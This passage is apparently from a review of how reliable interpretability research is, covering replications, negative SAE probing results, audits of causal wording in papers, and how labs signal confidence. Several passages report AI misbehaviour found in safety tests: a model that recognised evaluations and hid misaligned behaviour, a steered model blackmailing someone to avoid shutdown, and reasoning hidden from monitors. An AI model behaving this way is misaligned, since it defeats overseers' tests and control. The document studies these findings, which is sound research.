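- **Relations.** They interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configuration.** They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested position and development on heads that attend to the previous token. For a text of n tokens, a head's score is

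R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1),

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. Trott measured this score in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size.

The timing was very consistent. Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and a single curve based on training time explained 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Larger models developed it somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between models of different sizes. The claim that Pythia models develop previous-token heads early in training is therefore better supported than a claim that names a layer.

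These models share a design and training data, so they are an easy test. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't show what the model uses them for. Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like, so a claim about "language models" in general needs at least a list of the models it is meant to cover.

Chughtai and colleagues had found a similar split in their small networks. They believed that every network used the algorithm they had proposed, but the representations each network learned varied with the random seed. The later dispute over that algorithm shows another difficulty. Finding the same pattern in many networks is evidence that the pattern is common, but if the explanation is wrong, it will be wrong for all of them.

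### Second Look Research

Researchers have little incentive to repeat each other's work, since it takes a long time and rarely leads to a major publication. Second Look Research, which replicates AI safety studies, ran a fellowship in summer 2026 to get more replications done. The post *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* advertised it.

In its founding statement, the group says replicators should write the code from scratch and then check the baselines, the statistics and whether the effect is limited to one family of models. They should ask the original researchers for feedback, and publish the researchers' reply if the two sides still disagree. The group predicts that most replications will find that everything works, apart from a few very minor issues.

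The fellows have repeated an interpretability study that links attacks on image classifiers to interference between features that share the same directions, and extended it to a vision transformer. Their other projects were about behaviour or training. The group reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for newer models such as GPT-5.5. It also found incomplete code, and settings that differed from those in the papers. It now plans to rerun selected experiments whenever a new model comes out, for up to about $5,000 each. One reader of the plan pointed out that new models may have been trained on the original papers, and may identify a famous scenario as a likely test.

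The group grew out of its founder's complaint on the forum LessWrong that several well-received safety papers were hard to replicate. The founder also wrote that one popular paper was mostly false but looked good because of a very specific evaluation, and declined to name it, saying that a fair critique would take about ten hours. One critic replied that a claim of frequent failures without examples was indistinguishable from noise. Others, including experienced safety researchers, agreed that many papers don't replicate well, and several people offered money for the work.

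The same disagreement came up again in the comments on *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*. A commenter asked for a case in which an early replication would have saved real effort. Someone replied with a Redwood Research study on adversarial training, whose authors had later said that parts of their write-up were misleading. The study is a good example of an overstated claim, but it was neither a failed replication nor an interpretability study. The critics are right that this exchange doesn't show that failures are common, but they aren't necessarily rare, since people who find a problem often have no time to document it.

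No overall replication rate exists for interpretability claims. Joshi and colleagues recorded replication status in their audit of 50 papers, but they sampled papers rather than completed replications. Second Look's results can't be used to estimate the rate either, because the group deliberately favours influential papers and ones that seem unlikely to replicate. An estimate would need a random sample of claims and an agreed definition of success at each level. Even then, if 20 of 30 claims held up, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 83%.

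## Negative results from practical use

A finding can pass every replication and still have no practical use because a simpler method does the same job. For example, someone who wants to block harmful requests could detect them with a feature labelled "harmful request". Even if the label looks very convincing, the feature has to be compared with other ways of detecting such requests.

Tests of practical use compare a method with the simplest working alternative to show whether its findings were worth the effort. The earlier comparisons with random baselines show only whether the method found anything. Researchers can also score a practical task without judging any explanation, since a detector, for example, either catches a harmful prompt or misses it.

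### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Their team had built Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Google's Gemma 2 models, so they had good reason to hope for a positive result. They expected a probe that uses only a few SAE features to detect the relevant concept without relying on accidental patterns in the training data. They therefore expected it to beat an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation, on unfamiliar prompts.

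The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when a jailbreak had worked. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests with jailbreaks added, and harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed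 only about half the gap.

The autoencoders had also lost information. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would therefore have missed most of the loss.

The autoencoder features did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the main comparison. That probably helped the linear probe too, so the results slightly understate what the autoencoders contributed.

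Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They said their own experiment wouldn't have been enough to change course, but other groups were getting similar results.

### A wider test of probing

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of those groups (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page. To simulate a practitioner's choice of method, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on each task, kept the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes as an extra option. If the probes are useful, the final score should rise. This design avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever did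 best on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected the probes to be more useful under difficult conditions, but they found no meaningful average gain when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When the training data contained wrong labels, or the test data differed in kind from the training data, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

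A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

How often SAE probes won depended heavily on the baseline. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that read the whole prompt instead of only its last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a sample of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes read the whole prompt too, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from using a weak baseline.

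Among eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Steering 500 concepts

Detecting a concept and producing it are different jobs, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both. (Wu also led the reply to Makelov and colleagues.) They took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope features and steered two Gemma models towards each one while the models followed unrelated instructions. A language model rated every response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

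3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. A fluent response full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge scores nothing if it ignores the user's question.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
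| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made them much better for detection but slightly worse for steering. A representational claim can therefore be well supported even when the matching causal claim fails. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, scored 0.914 on detection, so a score of 0.917 on this benchmark is little evidence about a model's internals.

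Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor feature descriptions accounted for at least part of the SAE result. Steering with a mislabeled feature will produce the wrong concept, however well the feature works.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by replacing the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag, removed those that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the site's forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Skipping the removal step made only a modest difference, so features that matched a tag often produced the concept too.

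This is good evidence that SAE features can steer a model, but weaker evidence that they rival fine-tuning. LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts, and it might also have done better with the new, simpler labels, as prompting did. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still outperformed the autoencoders, despite the claim in the paper's full title that they outperform "simple baselines".

### The pragmatic turn

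By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new approach, in which researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress towards that goal. They first try methods that take little effort, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

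The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. Looking back, it couldn't say how a given improvement affected any use of the autoencoders, and thought it had learned far more from practical tasks.

Google DeepMind's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it was good at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a steering direction for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features didn't beat it. The direction might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it might cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raises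 this possibility but doubts that it explains the result.

A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, researchers can try to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. The team also warns against trusting any proxy too much. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

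Joshi and colleagues think this warning points to a deeper problem. Success on a proxy is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They attribute the failures of SAE probes to training data that didn't settle which features should carry over to new data. The living-room feature fits this account, because a feature for the phrase and a feature for the idea make the same predictions in English sentences, and only sentences in another language can distinguish them. They recommend stating the assumptions under which a result should carry over, and checking them before anyone relies on the method.

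They are right about the limits of a good proxy score. An AUROC of 0.999 on two unfamiliar jailbreaks doesn't show how the linear probe would do on a third. But the probe did work on those two without a guarantee that it would, and existing guarantees cover only some kinds of concept. Until they cover more, someone who needs a detector will have to keep testing it on new kinds of prompt.

Others object to giving up on full explanations. Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening in a model, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that still closely match the model's behaviour. One reader doubted in the comments that full understanding is attainable, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail, more than any person could hold in mind.

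A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a different objection, that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics before he worked it out. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team also says it can't rule out that reverse-engineering would succeed with more time. The SAE results don't settle whether it would, because they cover only current versions of one method.

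### Failures that nobody publishes

Despite the many papers on autoencoders, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks. One was about separating geographical facts, and the other was about removing knowledge of bioweapons from a model.

Researchers may have had few failures to report, but they also have reasons not to publish them. Showing convincingly that a method failed takes extra work, because readers can suspect that the researchers used it badly. Smith and colleagues retrained their autoencoders on chat data partly to make the comparison fair. Even then, they found it hard to decide what the result meant for other tasks, and they didn't consider the work a good fit for a paper. Other teams drop a method without explaining why. One commenter thanked the DeepMind team for writing about its change of direction, because "most people pivot quietly".

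Missing failures can badly distort a reader's estimate of a method. Suppose 20 teams each try it on a different task and it helps on six. If all six successes appear in print but only two of the 14 failures do, the method will seem to work 75% of the time instead of 30%. Reading the eight papers more carefully won't fix this, since every one of them may be accurate. In general, the apparent success rate is

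ps/(ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the true rate, s is the share of successes that researchers publish and f is the share of failures. If researchers published half the failures and every success, the apparent rate here would be about 46%. Nobody seems to have measured s or f for interpretability, so readers can lower their estimates but can't say by how much. The bias could also reverse if a method goes out of fashion and its failures become easier to publish than its successes.

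Some negative results appear in forum posts. In April 2024, Google DeepMind posted a collection of replications and negative results that fell below its bar for a paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Major conferences sometimes accept negative results too, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published the study of 113 tasks in 2025. The same researchers had posted earlier results online a few months before. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new results "substantially more negative", so anyone who read only the first post would have been too optimistic.

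### What one failure rules out

A linear probe performed best in DeepMind's comparison. Linear probes are an interpretability method, but some readers still took the team's change of direction as a verdict on the whole field. One long-standing sceptic said the outcome was entirely foreseeable. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes scepticism and outright dismissal as familiar reactions, even as the number of successes rises quickly. Potts defends the field despite having co-written AxBench, which reported a negative result about a method.

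The experiments don't show why the autoencoders did worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could do worse than a linear probe. The autoencoders may also have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly, and better training might fix that. Or they may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, in which case a probe would be no more likely to rely on the right features than on the wrong ones.

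The three studies are also not fully independent. All of them used Gemma Scope autoencoders, and two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on the study of 113 tasks. That study repeated its main experiments on a Llama model with different autoencoders, which makes it unlikely that a flaw in Gemma Scope explains all three failures. Still, three failures with largely the same tools are weaker evidence than three unrelated ones.

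The choice of task also matters. Linear probes are well suited to detecting a concept chosen in advance, while autoencoders have a better record of revealing things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person. The DeepMind team still recommends autoencoders for this kind of exploration. Even in detection, not all their results are bad. The team cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAE features seemed better for detecting personal information, although they did worse on English-only data.

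## Audits of the wording of published papers

Most readers of an interpretability paper never rerun its experiments, so they depend on the researchers' wording. An audit checks whether that wording fits the evidence. The auditors pick out the claims in a sample of papers, then rate how strong each claim is and how strong a claim the method behind it can support. They count the claims that are stronger than their methods can support.

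Medical researchers have audited the wording of published papers for years. In *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018) examined the 50 health studies shared most in 2015. Two trained reviewers independently rated how well each study supported a causal conclusion and how strong its language was, and a third settled the final rating. The reviewers judged the language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the studies.

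That kind of judgement is slow. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) used keyword searches to cover far more papers in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers with words related to explainability or interpretability, of which only 128, or 0.7%, included any study with people. But a keyword search can't show which papers needed such a study, since many may have made no claim about human understanding. The two audits of interpretability papers are much smaller, and both apply a fixed set of rules to each paper.

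### From verbs to evidence

Joshi and colleagues based their audit on Pearl's ladder. Their codebook places both methods and wording on its three rungs.

| Rung | Methods that reach it | Wording that claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, attention patterns, records of when SAE features activate | "predicts", "correlates with", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering, edits to weights | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
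| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "controls", "the circuit" |

The gap score is the claim's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if the method's rung is higher.

Suppose a probe on layer 11 predicts with 92% accuracy whether a model will refuse a request. The researcher might write:

> Layer 11 encodes the model's decision to refuse.

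A probe is on the bottom rung and "encodes" is on the top one, so this sentence has a gap of two. It suggests that the model has made a decision by layer 11 and stored it there, but the probe might only be detecting that a request is harmful. A version that fits the evidence would be:

> On prompts like those we tested, a probe can decode refusal from layer 11. We have not tested whether the model uses this information, and the probe may be detecting harmfulness instead.

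This wording has a gap of zero. Writing "Layer 11 may encode the model's decision to refuse" would not have closed the gap, because under the codebook annotators score a hedged claim as if it had no hedge and only lower their confidence rating. The rule is harsh on careful authors, but readers learn from "may" only that the researcher is unsure, whereas they can learn from the second sentence which experiment is missing.

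An annotator who checks only the verb can also miss a weakly supported word elsewhere in the claim. For example, the claim that a single direction mediates refusal would pass, because "mediates" and ablation are both on the middle rung, but the word "single" is weakly supported.

### Fifty papers and 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers that appeared between 2021 and 2026 at major conferences and workshops, in a journal or as preprints. They chose the papers to cover the main types of method, such as circuit discovery and steering, rather than sampling at random. They have not published the list and name only two of the papers, both as examples of careful wording.

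A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read each paper, copied out the claims word for word and assigned the rungs, using the codebook and five worked examples. The researchers defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

One claim could not be scored. Of the other 185, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. So a reader could take the wording of 99 claims, or 53.5%, as stronger than the evidence. In 12 of the 99, the gap depended only on a definite article or a conventional verb, and excluding them lowers the share to 47.0%. The average rate was highest for papers on circuit discovery (64%) and lowest for applied papers (35%), which mostly describe how well a system performs. There were only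 seven applied papers, though.

The codebook made a high figure likely. About four in five claims relied on interventions and the rest on observation. None had a method on the top rung, so every claim that used "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" in the codebook's sense counted as a gap. The top rung seems too high for some of this wording. The codebook also puts statements of the form "this head does X" there, but Wang and colleagues tested directly whether their name movers copy names. Such a test can support a claim about what the heads do without reasoning about counterfactuals.

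To check the coding, Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims and codebook to seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before seeing the data, they had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. Agreement passed this threshold for methods (0.66) but not for claims (0.56). All seven models chose the same rung for the method in 70% of cases, but for the wording in only 34%. The method is therefore the better place to start when judging how strong a claim is, because its rung is easier to agree on.

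The share of claims with gaps also varied by model, from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large. With Claude Opus 4.5, it was 42% from a single fixed prompt and 53.5% in the original session, which had more tools and human oversight. The range of 47–54% is too narrow because it reflects only one decision about conventional wording, and changing the annotator can move the result by 30 percentage points. For these 50 papers, a fairer estimate is between a third and two thirds of claims. Even that range assumes the codebook is right, because all seven models used it and no independent human coders have repeated the work.

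The mapping from wording to rungs is unsettled even in the researchers' own guidance. Their codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. An author could follow the checklist, write "encodes" after a probing experiment, and get a two-rung gap in the audit.

### Do larger gaps predict failed replications?

Overstated wording would be more worrying if findings described that way were more likely to fail. Joshi and colleagues collected data that could test this by searching later papers, reports of problems with the code, forum posts and authors' retrospectives for attempts to replicate each claim. They coded a successful replication as 0, a partial one as 0.5 and a failure as 1, and marked claims for which they found no evidence.

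The audit reports no result on whether larger gaps go with worse replication. Its analysis script includes tables of replication status with a significance test, but that part was switched off.

In one of the five worked examples, the paper's wording was up to two rungs above its evidence, yet several groups had independently replicated its findings. This is only one paper, on a mathematically constrained problem, so it is weak evidence about the general pattern. A full comparison of wording with replication would have its own bias, because it could include only claims that somebody had tried to replicate.

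### Assumptions that researchers leave unstated

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for a different mismatch. A validation metric, such as a faithfulness score, measures what happened when researchers intervened on a model. To conclude that a particular mechanism was responsible, researchers also need identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would single out that mechanism. For example, researchers who use activation patching must assume that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. That assumption was false in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network.

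Lin and Liu chose ten papers on purpose to cover several types of method, including well-known work on circuits and sparse autoencoders. A single coder assessed each one. None of the abstracts stated a basis for identifying a causal effect, although two made explicit causal claims and the other eight made implicit ones. The coder also answered three questions about each paper:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
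|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers state their identification assumptions in a dedicated section? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Did they run a test that could have refuted an assumption? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Did they treat a validation metric as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, "partly" means that the researchers discussed some assumptions elsewhere in the text. The two papers with a "no" in the last row, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, are both about ways validation can fail.

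Some of these codes are debatable. The coder answered "no" to the second question for Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect objects. But Wang and colleagues had used a completeness test to look for missing parts of the circuit, and found signs of them. That looks like a test of one of the assumptions Lin and Liu wanted checked, that the circuit includes every relevant pathway. Lin and Liu also describe the study as patching ten heads, although the circuit has 26. They have released their evidence for each paper, so other researchers can recode it.

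Two people then independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Lin and Liu measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two coders achieve:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On the disclosure of assumptions, the coders agreed on 57% of papers. Chance alone would have produced about 42%, so kappa was (0.57 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or 0.26. For the other questions it was between 0.43 and 0.56.

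The coders mainly disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations count as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, because coders would have easily recognised clearly stated assumptions. But a vague rubric or abstracts with too little information would produce the same disagreement.

Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a validation metric as causal support, depending on how they resolved disagreements. These counts are rough, because a second coder of the same papers agreed only weakly with the stricter version, with a kappa of 0.25 on this question and 0.08 on disclosure. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders treated a metric this way, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on the pitfalls of patching has made researchers more careful, which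 is plausible but hard to establish from so few papers.

Neither coder found a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the 30 papers. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result, but it adds almost nothing to the first audit, because an abstract can't show which sections the main text contains. The ten papers whose main texts the coder searched are better evidence. Even if those ten had been a random sample, finding no such section would be consistent with up to about a quarter of all papers having one.

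### Convention, compression and hedging

Researchers can reasonably reply to complaints about their verbs that specialists know what they mean. Joshi and colleagues accept that "encodes" often means no more than "is decodable from", and that "the circuit" may just be a name for the circuit that the researchers found. They wanted to measure how a policymaker or someone skimming the abstract could misread a claim, whatever its authors intended. They did not test any readers, so the audit shows only how often a misreading is possible.

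A weaker verb may not prevent a misreading. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022), Haber and colleagues screened 1,170 articles from 18 prominent journals. The most common word linking a cause to an outcome in the abstracts was "associate", which authors often use to avoid a causal claim. More than half of the reviewers thought "association" had at least some causal implication. Interpretability researchers who replace "encodes" with "is associated with" could be misread in the same way, so they should also state what they haven't tested.

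Joshi and colleagues found gaps at almost the same rate in abstracts (53.3%) as in other sections (52.9%). If gaps arose mainly because abstracts leave little room for qualifications, they should be less common elsewhere in a paper. The evidence against this explanation is only moderate, because just 51 claims came from outside the abstracts. Even if those were a random sample of independent claims, the 52.9% figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

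Authors may also qualify a claim later in the paper. Joshi and colleagues gave "the circuit" in an abstract the same score whether or not the authors later mentioned that other circuits might exist. The annotator noted an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap, but the codebook had no separate field for qualifications elsewhere in the paper. The audit therefore can't show how many gaps a careful reader of the whole paper would still see.

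An abstract can also be more cautious than the full text. In *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021) compared the two in 60 medical papers from *The BMJ*. Nineteen abstracts avoided causal claims, but in 11 of those papers the methods or discussion suggested a causal aim. Auditing abstracts alone, as Lin and Liu did with their 30 papers, could therefore miss some causal claims and exaggerate others. Another 12 abstracts were inconsistent, usually because they set out to study an association and ended with a causal conclusion. Eleven of these were already inconsistent at submission, and peer review did not fix them.

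Qualifications in the main text help only readers who get that far, and later authors may drop them. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, an audit of diabetes guidelines, found that 27.2% of guideline statements differed in causal strength from the studies they cited. The auditors caution that such a difference is not necessarily an error by the guideline writers.

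Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. A low rate wouldn't show that the findings are trustworthy either, because the codebook puts careless and careful ablations on the same rung. The reviewers of the 50 health studies, by contrast, also looked for problems such as missing data and unmeasured confounders.

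## How laboratories and startups state their confidence

Joshi and colleagues scored one sentence at a time and ignored hedges. Organisations also signal confidence outside individual sentences, for example with a table of grades, a notice at the top of a page or a section on limitations, so readers need to look at these too to judge how sure a laboratory is about a result. These signals show only what an organisation chose to tell its readers. Its researchers may have privately believed something quite different, and may have done much more or less checking before publication than it reported.

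### A grade for each claim

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked how language models get better at predicting a text as they read more of it. They called this improvement in-context learning and measured it by comparing the model's error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th. They hypothesized that induction heads, like the second head in the A B C A B example, produce most of the improvement.

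The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, split the hypothesis into two claims and graded their evidence for each in three kinds of model.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention layers only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

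The grades summarise six arguments, which draw on 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations. One is that induction heads form and in-context learning improves sharply in the same short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence medium and correlational for every kind of model, since something else could have caused both changes. They then altered the architecture so that even a one-layer model could form induction heads, and in-context learning appeared there too. They graded that result medium for small models and weak for large ones. The strong grades come from small models, where removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the model does.

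This grading is close to what a careful reader needs. Each claim has its own grade, instead of one grade covering the whole paper, and the grades separate the strength of the evidence from its type. The abstract repeats the main contrast between strong causal evidence for small attention-only models and correlational evidence for larger ones.

The grades are vague, though. Olsson and colleagues do not define "strong" or "medium" with the table. For small models with MLPs, they grade the ablation evidence for the second claim as medium and causal, but in the text they call it "only suggestive", which sounds weaker. Each grade also reflects only the strongest argument, so a claim with three independent medium arguments gets the same grade as a claim with one.

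Later work has cast doubt on the claim that Olsson and colleagues had marked as least certain. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a compact description of the task. In its ablation experiments, the function-vector heads drove in-context learning. This isn't a clean refutation, because the later study tested how well models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, while Olsson and colleagues used a more general measure. One case is also far too few to show that their grades were calibrated.

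### Notices, tiers and coverage at Anthropic

Olsson and colleagues hoped to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence even when it isn't conclusive. Anthropic's interpretability team has done this a lot since, mostly in a much simpler way. Its Circuits Updates, the collections of short results mentioned earlier, open with a standing notice in which Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, rather than like a mature paper. The first part of the notice, where the team says it may never write a paper about some of the results, goes back at least to *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023).

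The notice is honest and hard to miss, but it applies equally to everything in an issue. In May 2026, the team described several similar-looking features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The team tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognised the test and refused. Steering up one of the features made the model blackmail the person, but steering up the others did not. The team wrote that this "suggests" the feature is causal in desperation-motivated behaviour, which is reasonable wording for a result from one scenario.

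A month later, Anthropic used the same notice for a project that already had a full paper. Researchers had trained autoencoders on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation instead of on each token. A language model judge preferred the new features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it was correct 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with ordinary ones. Readers need these numbers and the team's choice of verbs to judge the two projects, because the notice is the same for both.

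Anthropic also sorts whole publications into tiers. Its team's website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists full papers alongside "preliminary notes", "informal notes" and "small updates". Some of the one-line descriptions on the site preserve a hedge. For example, the site presents the main claim of the 2022 paper as a hypothesis that the researchers explored, so readers can see that the question is open, but it omits that the evidence was causal for small models and correlational for large ones.

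A coverage figure shows readers how often a method works, which neither a notice nor a tier can do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to particular prompts. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warned that even their successful examples captured only a small part of the mechanism. Readers could not have learned how often the method fails from the case studies alone.

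The 25% figure is the share of prompts for which the method produced something the researchers found satisfying, not their confidence in each explanation. A satisfying explanation could still be wrong. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the share could be quite different for prompts that somebody else picks.

### Findings from inside a model in safety documents

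Anthropic now uses interpretability in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of how Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that the company used gradient attribution to find causally important SAE features. Their labels included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

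That statement makes two claims. Gradient attribution estimates how much the output would change if a feature became slightly more or less active, and steering or ablation can confirm this prediction. The label is a separate claim about what the feature represents. A feature could have a large effect on the output and still have the wrong name, as the two "green" features showed, so evidence that the model used a feature isn't evidence that it felt guilt, or even represented guilt.

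Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 system card for the finding that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters for interpretability because it makes written reasoning a less reliable way to catch problems. The finding compares what models can do and doesn't identify a mechanism, and Lindsey doesn't claim that it does.

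Lindsey mainly describes how the team has changed direction over the past year, from trying to understand a network's mechanisms completely to doing research that it believes is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The time range makes this forecast easier to check than a general promise, although someone would have to define "help". Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

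The new work includes investigating the root causes of incidents, such as AI cyberattacks on real people and systems, and explaining them to the public. This needs stronger evidence than much of the earlier research did. Saying that an internal state caused an incident means that the model would have acted differently on that occasion without it. This is a counterfactual claim about a single case, which is on the top rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. An average effect over hundreds of test prompts can make such a claim plausible but can't establish it.

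Safety documents can also change after publication. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks from Mythos Preview, has a public changelog. Three days after the date on the cover, the company clarified that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. It also limited some statements to risks from failures like those it had identified in this model. The changelog is good practice, but anyone who had already quoted the document may have repeated a broader claim than Anthropic meant to make.

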